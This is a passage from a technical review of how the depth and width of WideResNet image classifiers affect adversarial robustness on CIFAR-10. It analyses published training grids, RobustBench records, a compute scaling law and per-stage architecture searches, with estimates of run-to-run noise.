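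The use of a targeted attack also limits the conclusion. More than a hundred ImageNet classes are dog breeds, and an untargeted attack can push a picture of one breed towards the most similar other breed. A random target is usually something unlike the dog, so the attack is harder. Accuracy at 16/255 under this attack is therefore not comparable with untargeted results at the same limit, and deeper networks may gain more or less when the attacker can choose the easiest wrong class. Testing with AutoAttack might have shown which, but it was released after the experiment.

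The more recent *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) compares the categories of an adversarially trained ResNet-101 and a ConvNeXt-L, a newer convolutional network, with those of people, but does not vary depth. Training used a perturbation limit of 4/255 and only three attack steps. Zimmerli (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, found that a tenfold increase in model size reduced attack success by 13.4% on average across 36 vision models. That result concerns total size, and the attacks were black-box, such as masks, image corruptions and changes of style, which do not use the network's gradients. Chau (2023) comes closer to the missing comparison and reports an optimal range for depth and width together, which would limit how far depth alone should be increased.

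## The CIFAR-10 grid that varied depth and width together

Gowal and colleagues made a comparison on CIFAR-10 that is missing on ImageNet, between a deeper network and a wider one that uses the same amount of compute. They trained WideResNets at four depths (28, 34, 40 and 46 layers) and three widening factors (10, 15 and 20). They trained each of the twelve shapes twice, once on CIFAR-10 alone and once with 500,000 extra images. Earlier work had found that a wider network or a deeper one, such as a WRN-106-8, could be more robust, but according to Gowal and colleagues, no controlled experiment on CIFAR-10 had varied both depth and width.

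### Training and scoring

Every network in the grid used the same training recipe, with the plain min-max loss and PGD-10 at a step size of 2/255 and a perturbation limit of 8/255. The learning rate started at 0.1 and fell tenfold halfway through training and again at three quarters. Weight decay was 0.0005.

Without extra data, training made 200 passes over CIFAR-10 in batches of 128. The extra images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large collection of small web pictures, and a separate classifier trained on clean CIFAR-10 images labeled them. With the extra data, each batch contained 512 CIFAR-10 images and 512 extra ones. Training ran for 19,500 steps, which is again about 200 passes over CIFAR-10, plus 20 over the extra images.

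Gowal and colleagues trained two networks for each cell of the grid. From each run they kept the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy under PGD-40 on 1,024 validation images, and they reported the run that did better on those images. They trained the ordinary WRN-28-10 ten times instead of twice.

The final scores come from a strong mixture of attacks on the full test set. It starts with AutoPGD, the self-adjusting version of PGD in AutoAttack, using five restarts of 100 steps on each of AutoAttack's two losses. Next comes MultiTargeted, which aims at individual wrong classes instead of just moving away from the right one, with ten restarts of 200 steps.

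The mixture leaves out FAB and Square Attack but gives almost the same scores as AutoAttack. On two published networks it found robust accuracies of 53.38% and 59.47%, compared with 53.42% and 59.53% on the AutoAttack leaderboard. *RobustBench* (2020) also reports that combining AutoAttack with MultiTargeted sometimes gives slightly lower scores than AutoAttack alone. The choice of attack therefore matters much less here than in comparisons that rely on PGD-20.

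### The twelve networks

The parameter counts below are calculated from the layer sizes. Gowal and colleagues give a slightly higher count for WRN-34-20, 186 million. They also reported the accuracies, and "robust" means accuracy under the attack mixture.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Clean | Robust | Clean, extra data | Robust, extra data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 36.5 | 84.85% | 50.80% | 90.93% | 58.41% |
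| WRN-28-15 | 82.0 | 86.91% | 51.79% | 91.71% | 59.81% |
| WRN-28-20 | 145.8 | 86.87% | 51.78% | 91.63% | 59.90% |
| WRN-34-10 | 46.2 | 86.42% | 51.18% | 91.45% | 58.52% |
| WRN-34-15 | 103.8 | 86.40% | 51.12% | 91.84% | 59.61% |
| WRN-34-20 | 184.5 | 87.32% | 52.91% | 92.14% | 60.90% |
| WRN-40-10 | 55.8 | 86.27% | 51.89% | 91.47% | 59.47% |
| WRN-40-15 | 125.6 | 86.94% | 52.18% | 91.66% | 60.44% |
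| WRN-40-20 | 223.2 | 86.62% | 53.19% | 91.98% | 60.97% |
| WRN-46-10 | 65.5 | 85.98% | 52.02% | 91.71% | 59.40% |
| WRN-46-15 | 147.4 | 86.73% | 52.74% | 91.78% | 60.56% |
| WRN-46-20 | 262.0 | 87.22% | 53.24% | 92.08% | 61.14% |

The largest network is the most robust in both settings, and the smallest is the least robust. The largest has about seven times as many parameters as the smallest and scores 2.44 points higher without extra data and 2.73 points higher with it. The extra images helped far more than size did, adding more than 7 points to every network.

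Adding six layers at a fixed width raised robust accuracy in 15 of 18 cases across the two settings. Widening by one step at a fixed depth raised it in 14 of 16. Greater depth and greater width both generally help, although several of the changes in accuracy are smaller than the variation between runs.

The results for depth differ from those of ordinary training. Zagoruyko and Komodakis found that accuracy on clean images improved with depth up to 28 layers but fell at 40. Their WRN-40-8 was less accurate than WRN-22-8, which has half the parameters. In the adversarial grid, going from 28 to 40 layers raised robust accuracy by 0.39 to 1.41 points at all three widths, with and without extra data.

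### A deeper and a wider network of equal size

Only one pair of networks in the grid has parameter counts within 10% of each other. WRN-46-15 has 147.4 million parameters and WRN-28-20 has 145.8 million. Their layer sizes imply 21.3 and 20.9 billion multiply-adds respectively, and Gowal and colleagues report that both took about five hours to train on their hardware. The two are therefore closely matched in parameters, computation and training time, but less so in memory, because the deeper network's convolutions output about 25% more activations.

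WRN-46-15 was more robust by 0.96 percentage points without extra data and by 0.66 with it, or 96 and 66 images on a test set of 10,000.

The ten runs of WRN-28-10 give an idea of how much of these gaps could be chance. Their robust accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.23 points without extra data and 0.25 with it. For the difference between two independent runs, the standard deviation is √2 times as large, or 0.33 and 0.35 points. The observed gaps are 3.0 and 1.9 times those values. If the variation follows a normal distribution, chance alone would produce gaps at least this large about 0.3% of the time without extra data and 6% of the time with it. The result without extra data is fairly strong evidence for the deeper network. The result with extra data also favors the deeper network but would not be convincing on its own.

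This calculation treats each reported score as a single run, though each is the better of two. Choosing the better run should raise the scores and narrow their spread, but the effect is probably small. With 1,024 validation images, a robust accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, while two runs typically differ by a few tenths of a point. Some of that error cancels because both runs are evaluated on the same images, but the choice between them still can't have been much better than random.

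A more serious weakness is that the noise estimate comes from the smallest network in the grid. Larger networks might vary more from run to run, and Gowal and colleagues did not repeat any of them ten times. Scores also differ between implementations. Rice and colleagues' WRN-34-20 reached 53.38%, while the one in the grid reached 52.91% under the same attack mixture. Gowal and colleagues describe the settings as the same but mention slight differences in preprocessing and initialisation as possible causes. This 0.47-point difference doesn't affect comparisons within the grid, because all its networks share one code base, but it is half the size of the larger gap between WRN-46-15 and WRN-28-20.

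The advantage of the deeper WRN-46-15 over the wider WRN-28-20 comes from a larger share of its correct classifications staying correct under attack. Without extra data, the share was 60.8% for WRN-46-15 and 59.6% for WRN-28-20. With extra data, the shares were 66.0% and 65.4%. Clean accuracy without extra data was slightly lower for WRN-46-15, at 86.73% against 86.87%, a gap well within the deviation of 1.20 points among the ten WRN-28-10 runs. In Xie and Yuille's ImageNet networks, by contrast, most of the gain from depth came with higher clean accuracy.

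Another comparison also supports depth. WRN-40-15 has 14% fewer parameters than WRN-28-20 but beat it by 0.40 points without extra data and 0.54 points with extra data. Both comparisons use WRN-28-20, so they aren't independent. If WRN-28-20's runs happened to be poor, both deeper networks would look better than they should.

### Gains per doubling of parameters

The grid's end points allow a rough comparison of depth and width across all twelve networks. The following figures were calculated from the published results and do not appear in Gowal and colleagues' paper.

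Going from 28 to 46 layers multiplies the parameters by 1.80 at every width, which is 0.85 of a doubling (log₂ 1.80). Without extra data, this raised robust accuracy by 1.22 points at width 10, 0.95 at width 15 and 1.46 at width 20. The average gain was 1.21 points, or about 1.4 points per doubling of parameters. Going from width 10 to width 20 quadruples the parameters (two doublings) and raised robust accuracy by an average of 1.31 points over the four depths, or about 0.65 points per doubling.

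| | Average gain | Doublings | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 28 to 46, no extra data | 1.21 points | 0.85 | 1.4 points |
| Width 10 to 20, no extra data | 1.31 points | 2 | 0.65 points |
| Depth 28 to 46, extra data | 0.99 points | 0.85 | 1.2 points |
| Width 10 to 20, extra data | 1.78 points | 2 | 0.9 points |

The gains per doubling of multiply-adds would be almost identical, because all twelve networks have even stages.

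By this measure, depth was about twice as effective as width without extra data, but only about a third more effective with extra data. The difference between the two rates was 0.78 points without extra data and 0.29 points with it. Based on the run-to-run deviations, the standard errors of these differences are about 0.24 and 0.26 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the first difference but could explain the second.

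These rates summarize the grid poorly. The depth rate is a slight extrapolation, because going from 28 to 46 layers is less than one doubling. Both rates also assume that each doubling adds the same number of points, which the individual steps don't support. Without extra data, adding six layers gained 0.28 points on average from depth 28, 0.68 from depth 34 and 0.25 from depth 40. For width, the gain per doubling rose from 0.4 points between widths 10 and 15 to 1.0 between widths 15 and 20. With extra data, it fell from 1.0 to 0.75. This reversal is more likely to be noise than a real change in the value of width.

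Depth still has the advantage when all twelve results are used instead of only the end points. Without extra data, a least-squares fit gives a gain of 1.5 points per doubling of depth and 0.64 per doubling of width. With extra data, the gains are 1.3 and 0.9 points. The fit's typical error with extra data is 0.26 points, about what run-to-run variation alone would produce. Without extra data it is 0.37 points, well above that level, mainly because of one network.

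### The networks that break the pattern

That network is WRN-34-15. It is deeper than WRN-28-15 and has 27% more parameters, yet its robust accuracy is 0.67 points lower without extra data and 0.20 points lower with extra data. Without extra data, it also scores marginally below WRN-34-10, which has less than half its parameters. The least-squares fit predicts 51.97% for it, 0.85 points above the actual score of 51.12%.

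A shortfall of 0.85 points is more than three times the deviation of 0.23 measured on WRN-28-10. There is no obvious reason for this combination of depth and width to perform badly, since its neighbours on every side of the grid fit the trend better. An unlucky pair of runs is more plausible, and if so, the larger networks may vary more than estimated from WRN-28-10. An error of 0.85 points in either WRN-46-15 or WRN-28-20 would nearly cancel the 0.96-point gap between them or almost double it.

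The ranking of WRN-46-10 and WRN-28-15 depends on whether extra data is used. WRN-46-10, which is deeper but has 20% fewer parameters, led by 0.23 points without extra data and trailed by 0.41 with it. Neither gap is much larger than the variation expected between two runs, so the reversal could be noise. However, the same reversal appears against WRN-28-20, which has more than twice as many parameters as WRN-46-10. WRN-46-10 led by 0.24 points without extra data and trailed by 0.50 with it.

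This may be because wide networks need more images to make use of their parameters. Widening from 10 to 20 added an average of 1.31 points without the extra images and 1.78 with them, and the gain was larger with them at all four depths. The average gain from depth fell from 1.21 to 0.99 points, a change small enough to be noise. A comparison on CIFAR-10 alone could therefore make wide networks look worse than they would with more data.

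### One recipe for every size

A fixed recipe makes the grid a controlled experiment, but it does not guarantee that every network trains at its best. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, argue that wider networks need a different balance in the loss. They write the training objective as

L(θ, x, y) + λ · max over δ of [ L(θ, x + δ, y) − L(θ, x, y) ]

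The first term is the loss on the clean image. The second is the increase in loss that the attack can cause, weighted by λ. With λ = 1 the clean losses cancel, leaving the plain min-max loss that Gowal and colleagues used throughout the grid.

Wu and colleagues define perturbation stability as the share of images whose predicted class stays the same under every allowed perturbation, including images the network misclassifies. They trained 34-layer WideResNets of several widths with TRADES, keeping the weight on its penalty at 6. As width increased, clean accuracy rose but perturbation stability fell steadily, and the network with a widening factor of 5 was slightly more robust than the one with a factor of 10. They explain the fall through the local Lipschitz constant, which measures how steeply the loss can change near an image. Their theoretical analysis links greater width to a larger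 constant.

They recommend increasing λ for wider networks. If they are right, a grid that keeps λ at 1 understates how much width can help, and part of depth's lead over width comes from that fixed setting.

Gowal and colleagues' results show little sign of this problem between widths 10 and 20. If wider networks were losing stability, a smaller share of their correct answers should stay correct under attack. This share, robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy, rose with width in seven of eight comparisons. The exception is at 28 layers without extra data, where it fell from 59.9% to 59.6%. This is only an indirect check, because perturbation stability also counts images that the network misclassifies. The grid also doesn't vary λ, so it can't show whether a larger λ would have raised the wide networks' scores further.

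The grid's default learning-rate schedule may have held back the larger networks. With extra data, the stepped schedule worked better for WRN-28-10 than a smooth cosine decay, but Gowal and colleagues preferred the cosine schedule for larger networks. They still kept the stepped schedule as the grid's default. This need not have affected WRN-46-15 and WRN-28-20 differently, since they are the same size, but nobody tuned the recipe separately for either.

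### How far the claim for depth goes

Gowal and colleagues conclude that, "for identical parameter count, deeper models can perform better." The word "can" is appropriate because they had one closely matched pair, in which the deeper network performed better in both data settings. Their conclusion does not rule out pairs in which the wider network performs better, or imply that adding layers to a given network always helps, which WRN-34-15 would contradict.

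The grid also doesn't identify a best ratio of depth to width. It stops at 46 layers and never goes below a widening factor of 10, so it has no example of a network that is too deep and thin. A WRN-94-10, with about 143 million parameters, would fit within the parameter count of WRN-46-15. It might be better still, or the trend might already have reversed. On ImageNet, *RobArch* (2023) found that making a network deeper and narrower within a fixed parameter budget improved robustness only until training became unstable.

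The claim also concerns whole networks rather than individual stages. Moving from WRN-28-20 to WRN-46-15 adds three blocks to each of the three stages and narrows all of them by a quarter. Most of the gain could come from the changes to one stage, and the network might have done better with another stage left unchanged. Separating the effects of each stage requires training networks with uneven stages, as Huang, Lu and colleagues later did with 343 depth settings and 512 width settings.

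Gowal and colleagues trained WRN-70-16, the best-known network from their paper, with TRADES, weight averaging and a different activation function, so it does not extend the grid either. At 267 million parameters, it is almost the same size as WRN-46-20, but its higher robust accuracy reflects those changes as well as its extra depth, so the pair does not give a clean comparison of depth with width.

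## WideResNet-70-16 and the record models that followed

WRN-70-16 combined several changes that had each helped in the experiments of Gowal and colleagues, including SiLU, a smooth alternative to the ReLU activation function. Their grid included neither the network's depth nor its width. The model set a record for robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and for the next three years researchers broke that record mostly by changing the training data rather than the architecture.

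### The first results

Trained without extra data, WRN-70-16 reached 57.20% accuracy against AutoAttack at the usual limit of 8/255. Gowal and colleagues trained WRN-34-20 with the same recipe and got 56.86%. The difference is 34 test images, about the same as the typical difference between two runs of the same small network.

Even if the difference is real, depth alone may not explain it. WRN-70-16 is also a fifth narrower and, calculated from the layer sizes, has 45% more parameters and needs 46% more multiply-adds.

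Without extra data, most of the improvement over earlier work came from the recipe. The previous best result was 53.74%, also from a WRN-34-20. The new recipe added 3.12 points to that architecture, and switching to WRN-70-16 added another 0.34. With extra data, the previous best was 59.53%, from a WRN-28-10. The new recipe and data raised that architecture to 62.80%, and WRN-70-16 reached 65.88%. The larger network contributed about half of the total gain, but it had seven times the parameters.

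The choice of extra images also mattered. When Gowal and colleagues trained WRN-70-16 with an older set of extra images, its accuracy under their attack mixture fell from 65.87% to 65.06%. This 0.81-point drop is more than twice the accuracy gap between WRN-34-20 and WRN-70-16 without extra data.

Researchers soon began using WRN-70-16 to confirm what they had found on smaller networks. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021), for example, used WRN-28-10 for most experiments and WRN-70-16 to test larger networks. The reason is training time, since WRN-28-10 reached its peak accuracy after 75 minutes in the original experiments without extra data, while WRN-70-16 took four hours. In April 2026, 13 of the 99 CIFAR-10 entries on the RobustBench leaderboard used WRN-70-16, a modified version of it, or a larger system that contained it.

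### Records from 2020 to 2024

In *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) kept the architecture and worked on robust overfitting. They used CutMix, which replaces part of a training image with part of another. CutMix stopped robust accuracy from falling late in training, so the averaged weights could keep improving. This raised WRN-70-16's robust accuracy from 57.14% to 60.07% under the attack mixture.

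They also added a million synthetic images from a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. The diffusion model was trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set, so the method needed no outside images. Synthetic images alone gave 63.58%, and adding CutMix raised this to 64.20%.

Later record models used more and better synthetic images. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021), by many of the same researchers, used 100 million images. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) used 50 million from a stronger generator and reached 70.69% robust accuracy, still with WRN-70-16. *Robust Principles* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) then modified the architecture and reached 71.07%. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) returned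 to standard WideResNets of other sizes and reached 73.71%.

The table gives AutoAttack accuracy. The parameter count for WRN-106-16 comes from its layer sizes.

| Work | Architecture | Parameters (millions) | Images added to CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues, 2020 | WRN-70-16 | 267 | none | 57.20% |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2020 | WRN-70-16 | 267 | real, from Tiny Images | 65.88% |
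| Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021 | WRN-70-16 | 267 | 1 million synthetic | 64.25% |
| Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021 | WRN-106-16 | 415 | 1 million synthetic | 64.64% |
| Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021 | WRN-70-16 | 267 | 500,000 real | 66.58% |
| *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, 2021 | WRN-70-16 | 267 | 100 million synthetic | 66.11% |
| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | WRN-70-16 | 267 | 50 million synthetic | 70.69% |
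| Peng and colleagues, 2023 | modified WRN-70-16 | about 267 | 50 million synthetic | 71.07% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | WRN-82-8 | 79 | 300 million synthetic | 71.59% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | WRN-94-16 | 366 | 300 million synthetic | 73.71% |

The record for robust accuracy without outside images rose by 16.5 points between 2020 and 2024. Better training and more synthetic data account for 13.5 of those points, because they raised the same architecture, WRN-70-16, from 57.20% to 70.69%. Changes in architecture can explain at most the other 3 points, and the last models in the table also had more training images. The order of the records is therefore very weak evidence about depth.

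### Comparisons that changed only the architecture

A few pairs of networks in these papers share a training recipe and a dataset. Rebuffi and colleagues trained each of four architectures twice without extra data, once with ordinary padding and cropping and once with CutMix. They tested the networks with the same attack mixture as in the grid.

| Architecture | Parameters (millions) | Padding and cropping | CutMix |
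|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 36.5 | 54.44% | 57.50% |
| WRN-34-10 | 46.2 | 55.13% | 58.09% |
| WRN-34-20 | 184.5 | 55.69% | 59.25% |
| WRN-70-16 | 267 | 57.17% | 60.07% |

The first step in the table adds only depth, and the second adds only width. Adding six layers increased the parameter count by 27% and gained 0.69 points with padding and cropping and 0.59 with CutMix. Doubling the width quadrupled the parameter count and gained 0.56 and 1.16 points, respectively. Depth gained more per added parameter with both augmentations, as it had in the grid.

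However, this only modestly supports the grid's result. Rebuffi and colleagues trained WRN-28-10 ten times with each augmentation and found standard deviations of 0.39 and 0.24 points. The difference between two independent runs would then have a standard deviation of 0.55 or 0.34 points, so either gain from depth could easily be due to chance.

The third step, from WRN-34-20 to WRN-70-16, gained 1.48 points with padding and cropping and 0.82 with CutMix. Gowal and colleagues had measured a gain of only 0.32 between the same two networks under the same attack mixture. With padding and cropping, WRN-70-16 scored almost the same in both papers, at 57.14% and 57.17%. WRN-34-20 fell from 56.82% to 55.69%, although Rebuffi and colleagues trained for longer and expected this to help. This drop of more than a point in the baseline is enough to change whether the larger network's advantage looks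 negligible or substantial.

The best test of depth among the record models is the comparison between WRN-106-16 and WRN-70-16. Both come from the same paper and have a widening factor of 16, and RobustBench lists a million synthetic images for each. WRN-106-16 has 36 more layers, which add 56% to both parameters and multiply-adds. Its accuracy against AutoAttack was 64.64%, 0.39 points higher than that of WRN-70-16. Its clean accuracy was almost the same, at 88.50% compared with 88.54% for WRN-70-16.

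That gain is about 0.6 points per doubling of parameters, or half the rate for depth in the grid. Depth may help less in networks that are already this deep, but the gap is small enough to be noise. There was also no wider network of the same size for comparison. A WRN-70-20 would have had 417 million parameters, against 415 million for WRN-106-16, and needed nearly the same computation. Training one would have repeated the grid's comparison of WRN-46-15 with WRN-28-20 at almost three times the size.

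Peng and colleagues compared their modified WRN-70-16 with the original under the same training. The modified network scored 0.38 points higher than the model of Wang and colleagues, and 1.31 points higher in another CIFAR-10 comparison (66.33% against 65.02%). These comparisons isolate the effect of architecture, but the modifications changed the first layers and the design of the residual blocks as well as depth and width, so the results can't show how much the new proportions contributed.

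Other pairs of models on the leaderboard do not isolate the effect of size. Wang and colleagues' WRN-28-10 scored 67.31% with 20 million synthetic images, while their WRN-70-16 scored 70.69% with 50 million.

### Bartoldson and colleagues' scaling law

Bartoldson and colleagues studied how to divide a fixed amount of training computation between a larger network and more images. They trained eight WideResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters on datasets of 5 to 100 million synthetic images. They also varied image quality, which they measured by Fréchet inception distance (FID). A lower FID means that the statistics of the generated images are closer to those of real ones.

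From these runs they fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts a network's loss from the resources used to train it. Their main version can be written as

L = A / N^α + B(1 + F)^ζ / D^β + E(1 + F)^ε

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images and F is the FID. L is the TRADES loss on the test set under PGD-40. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the dataset grows. The third is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and images.

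They first fitted A, B, E, α and β to 40 runs with their best generator, then held these fixed and fitted ζ and ε to runs with three other image sets. This gave A = 6.69, B = 9.89, E = 0.48, α = 0.24, β = 0.23, ζ = −0.28 and ε = 0.16. Because ε is positive and ζ is negative, worse images raise the loss that remains at the end and reduce the gain from adding more of them. The formula also predicted the loss well for two image sets left out of the fit.

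To find the best division, they needed the cost of training. One adversarial training step takes about as much computation as 27 forward passes:

- 20 for the ten attack steps, each with a forward pass and a backward pass to the image;
- 1 for the network's output on the clean image, which the attack needs;
- 6 for the TRADES loss and the update of the weights.

Total training compute was 7,822 × N × D operations, to within 1% in all the runs. The layer sizes give nearly the same figure. A standard WideResNet performs about 145 multiply-adds per parameter in a forward pass, or 290 operations if multiplications and additions are counted separately. Adversarial training takes the equivalent of 27 forward passes per example, compared with about 3 for ordinary training, so it needs 27 × 290 = 7,830 operations per parameter for each example.

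When L is minimised for a fixed amount of computation, the optimal N grows as the computation to the power 0.48 and the optimal D as the computation to the power 0.52, so parameters and images should grow at roughly the same rate. Bartoldson and colleagues also tried two other methods. One fitted the lowest loss reached at each level of computation, and the other used a formula in which poor images limit the benefit of adding more of them. The exponents differed somewhat, but all three methods indicated that Wang and colleagues' WRN-70-16 was too large for the computation used to train it.

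They tested this by training WRN-82-8 with the same amount of computation. Because it has 79 million parameters instead of 267 million, it could train on about 3.4 times as many examples. It scored 71.59% against AutoAttack, 0.9 points above the larger network. They then used more computation to train WRN-94-16 on 500 million synthetic examples, drawn from 300 million distinct images, and reached 73.71%.

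### Whether the law separates depth from width

The law uses only the total number of parameters, so it can't distinguish a deep network from a wide one. WRN-46-15 and WRN-28-20 differ by 1% in parameters. Combined with the paper's conversion from loss to accuracy, the law implies a gap of about 0.01 points between them, far smaller than the gaps measured in the grid.

Bartoldson and colleagues could have fitted separate terms for depth and width, at least roughly, because their eight networks include three depths at widening factor 4, three at factor 12 and two at factor 16. No two networks are close enough in size for a direct comparison. A formula with only N fits them well, which suggests that total size matters more than shape over this range, but shape could still account for a difference of a point or so.

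WRN-82-8 is more robust than WRN-70-16, which shows that a smaller network trained on more data can outperform a larger one, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of depth. WRN-82-8 is deeper and half as wide, but it was also trained on far more examples, and the scaling law predicted its advantage from its smaller size and additional training data alone. A fair test of its shape would compare it with a shallower network of similar size, such as WRN-28-15 with 82 million parameters, trained on the same images.

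The law also applies only to networks with even stages. The layer sizes of Huang and colleagues' width 10-10-4 network imply about 282 multiply-adds per parameter, nearly twice as many as in a standard WideResNet. For this network, the factor of 7,822 would become about 15,200, and the best division between parameters and images would change. The fitted constants might change too, since removing a million parameters from the last stage may affect robustness less than removing them elsewhere.

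Small networks are another weak point of the fit. Bartoldson and colleagues excluded runs that combined fewer than 100 million parameters with more than 10 million good-quality images, because small networks underfitted such large datasets. WRN-82-8 falls within the excluded range, but including those runs changed the constants only slightly, and the network did well in practice.

For much larger budgets, the law predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. To look for an explanation, three of the researchers tried to classify the attacked versions of the 2,629 test images that WRN-94-16 misclassified under AutoAttack. Assuming people would classify all the other images correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.46%. The attack seems to have changed some images so much that the original label no longer fitted, which would limit the accuracy of any network. However, the sample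 was only three people from one research group, and the estimated limit comes from extrapolating far beyond the training runs.

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) attribute more of the problem to the networks themselves. They studied the set of images that a network confidently assigns to one class, and estimated in how many independent directions those images vary. The estimate for an ordinary WideResNet was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with roughly 20 for natural images of the class. More robust networks had lower estimates, but even the best were far above the figure for natural images. They did not test whether more depth or width would lower the estimate.

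### The leaderboard in 2026 and the last stage

In April 2026, two years after its publication, WRN-94-16 still led the CIFAR-10 table on RobustBench. The second entry is the same trained network with an added operation, MeanSparse, that suppresses small variations in its internal features. It has higher accuracy than the original against AutoAttack, at 75.28%, but an attack adapted to MeanSparse lowers this to 73.10%. RobustBench ranks models by their lowest known robust accuracy, so the unmodified network stays in first place.

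The first 21 entries all contain a WideResNet. The highest-ranked entry without one is a ResNeSt-152, another kind of residual network, at 62.79%. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, Wang and colleagues' WRN-70-16 was still first on RobustBench, with 42.67% against AutoAttack. Smaller networks have also improved. A WRN-28-10 trained with 20 million synthetic images reached 67.73% on CIFAR-10, more than any WRN-70-16 from before 2023.

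None of the standard WideResNets in the record table has a reduced last stage. As in WRN-34-10, that stage holds about 76% of the parameters, or 203 million in WRN-70-16 and 279 million in WRN-94-16. Peng and colleagues departed from this practice, at least in their design rule, which leaves the last stage out of the width-to-depth ratio because, in their words, "reducing its capacity improves robustness". The rule therefore allows a small last stage but does not require one.

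WRN-34-R, which Huang and colleagues designed with a narrow last stage, scored 62.54% on the leaderboard with extra real data. WideResNet-A4, a later design by Huang, Lu and colleagues, scored 65.79%, also with extra data, which is within 0.1 points of the 65.88% that WRN-70-16 had reached in 2020. Neither network set a record, but their recipes and data differed from those of the record models, so their lower ranks are not evidence against a smaller last stage. To test whether a smaller last stage helps, researchers would have to shrink it while keeping the recipe and data the same.

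## Shrinking the last stage of WideResNet-34-10

Huang and colleagues tested whether a WideResNet needs its large last stage by changing the depth and width of each stage of WRN-34-10 separately. Narrowing the last stage from 640 channels to 256 raised robust accuracy under PGD-20 by more than two points, although it removed 63% of the network's parameters. Narrowing either earlier stage lowered robust accuracy. Under AutoAttack, which they ran on a larger network with the same proportions, the average gain was about one point.

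### The grid of 125 depth settings

All networks in this search were trained on CIFAR-10 with the plain min-max loss, using PGD-10 with a step size of 2/255 and a perturbation limit of 8/255. Training lasted 100 epochs, with the learning rate cut tenfold at epochs 75 and 90. Weight decay was 0.0002, less than half the value Gowal and colleagues used in their grid. The scores come from PGD-20 on the full test set.

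In the first experiment, each stage had 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 blocks, and the widening factor stayed at 10. This gives 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 networks, from 10 to 58 layers deep. The table lists the five most robust ones and WRN-34-10, with multiply-adds calculated from the layer sizes.

| Depth | Parameters (millions) | Multiply-adds (billions) | Clean | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9-7-1 | 22.19 | 7.60 | 86.84% | 54.03% |
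| 9-9-1 | 25.88 | 8.55 | 86.90% | 53.65% |
| 7-9-3 | 39.71 | 8.55 | 86.91% | 53.16% |
| 7-7-1 | 21.27 | 6.66 | 87.01% | 52.97% |
| 7-5-1 | 17.58 | 5.71 | 86.82% | 52.93% |
| 5-5-5 (WRN-34-10) | 46.16 | 6.66 | 87.06% | 51.43% |

WRN-34-10 ranked 45th. The top five networks each have one or three blocks in the last stage and at least five in every other stage. Some networks with more than 80 million parameters were less robust than some with 20 million.

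Huang and colleagues also mark ten networks that scored at least 52.5% and twenty that scored 50% or less. Eight of the ten best have a single block in the last stage. The twenty worst all have a single block in the first or second stage, and three of them also have a single block in the last stage. A short last stage therefore coincided with high robustness only when the earlier stages were deep enough.

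Among networks with about 20 million parameters, robust accuracy varied by about 6 points. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that an optimal shape may exist for a given parameter budget. But these networks differ greatly in computation. Depths 9-7-1 and 1-1-3 have exactly the same number of convolution weights, because two ordinary blocks in the last stage have as many as eight in the first plus six in the second. Depth 1-1-3 is among the twenty worst networks, at least 4 points below depth 9-7-1. It uses 1.94 billion multiply-adds, about a quarter as many as depth 9-7-1, so extra computation may explain much of that gap.

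Depth 7-7-1 allows a fairer comparison with WRN-34-10, since both have 15 blocks and need 6.66 billion multiply-adds. It scored 1.54 points higher with less than half the parameters. Depth 7-5-1 has fewer parameters and needs fewer multiply-adds than WRN-34-10, and it scored 1.50 points higher.

### Picking the best of 125 noisy scores

The highest of many noisy scores is probably partly luck. Huang and colleagues give one score per network in the grid, with no error range, but two architectures appear in more than one experiment. WRN-34-10 scored 51.43% in the depth experiment and 52.04% in the width experiment. The network with width 10-10-4 scored 54.28% in one table and 54.99% in another. Their clean accuracies also differ slightly, so these are probably separate training runs. The two differences, 0.61 and 0.71 points, imply a standard deviation of about 0.47 points between runs.

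Two pairs give only a rough estimate, but a second source points to similar values. Huang, Lu and colleagues trained four standard WideResNets three times each with the same loss and learning-rate schedule. The standard deviations under PGD-20 ranged from 0.03 to 0.40 points, with a root mean square of 0.27. A plausible standard deviation for the grid is therefore 0.3 to 0.5 points.

If all 125 networks were equally robust, the best score would exceed the true value by 2.58 standard deviations on average, or 0.8 to 1.3 points. This overstates the excess, because most of the networks were too weak to have a realistic chance of scoring highest. Nine networks in the grid have one block in the last stage and at least five in each of the others. If only those nine had a realistic chance and they were equally robust, the expected excess would be 1.49 standard deviations, or 0.4 to 0.7 points.

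Depth 9-7-1 scores 2.3 points above the average of WRN-34-10's two scores. Correcting for selection among nine contenders leaves a lead of 1.6 to 1.9 points, or about 1 point in the worst case. Selection alone is therefore unlikely to explain the advantage over the standard network.

The order within the top five is much less certain. Depth 9-7-1 beat depth 9-9-1 by 0.38 points, which is less than the typical difference between two runs of the same network. WRN-34-10's 45th place is also uncertain, because its second score of 52.04% would have put it above some of the 34 networks that scored between 51.43% and 52.5%.

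The pattern across the grid is stronger evidence than the best network's score. Of the 125 networks, 25 have a single block in the last stage. If the depth of that stage made no difference, two of the ten best networks would have a single block there on average, and the probability of eight or more would be about 1 in 30,000.

### Changing one stage at a time

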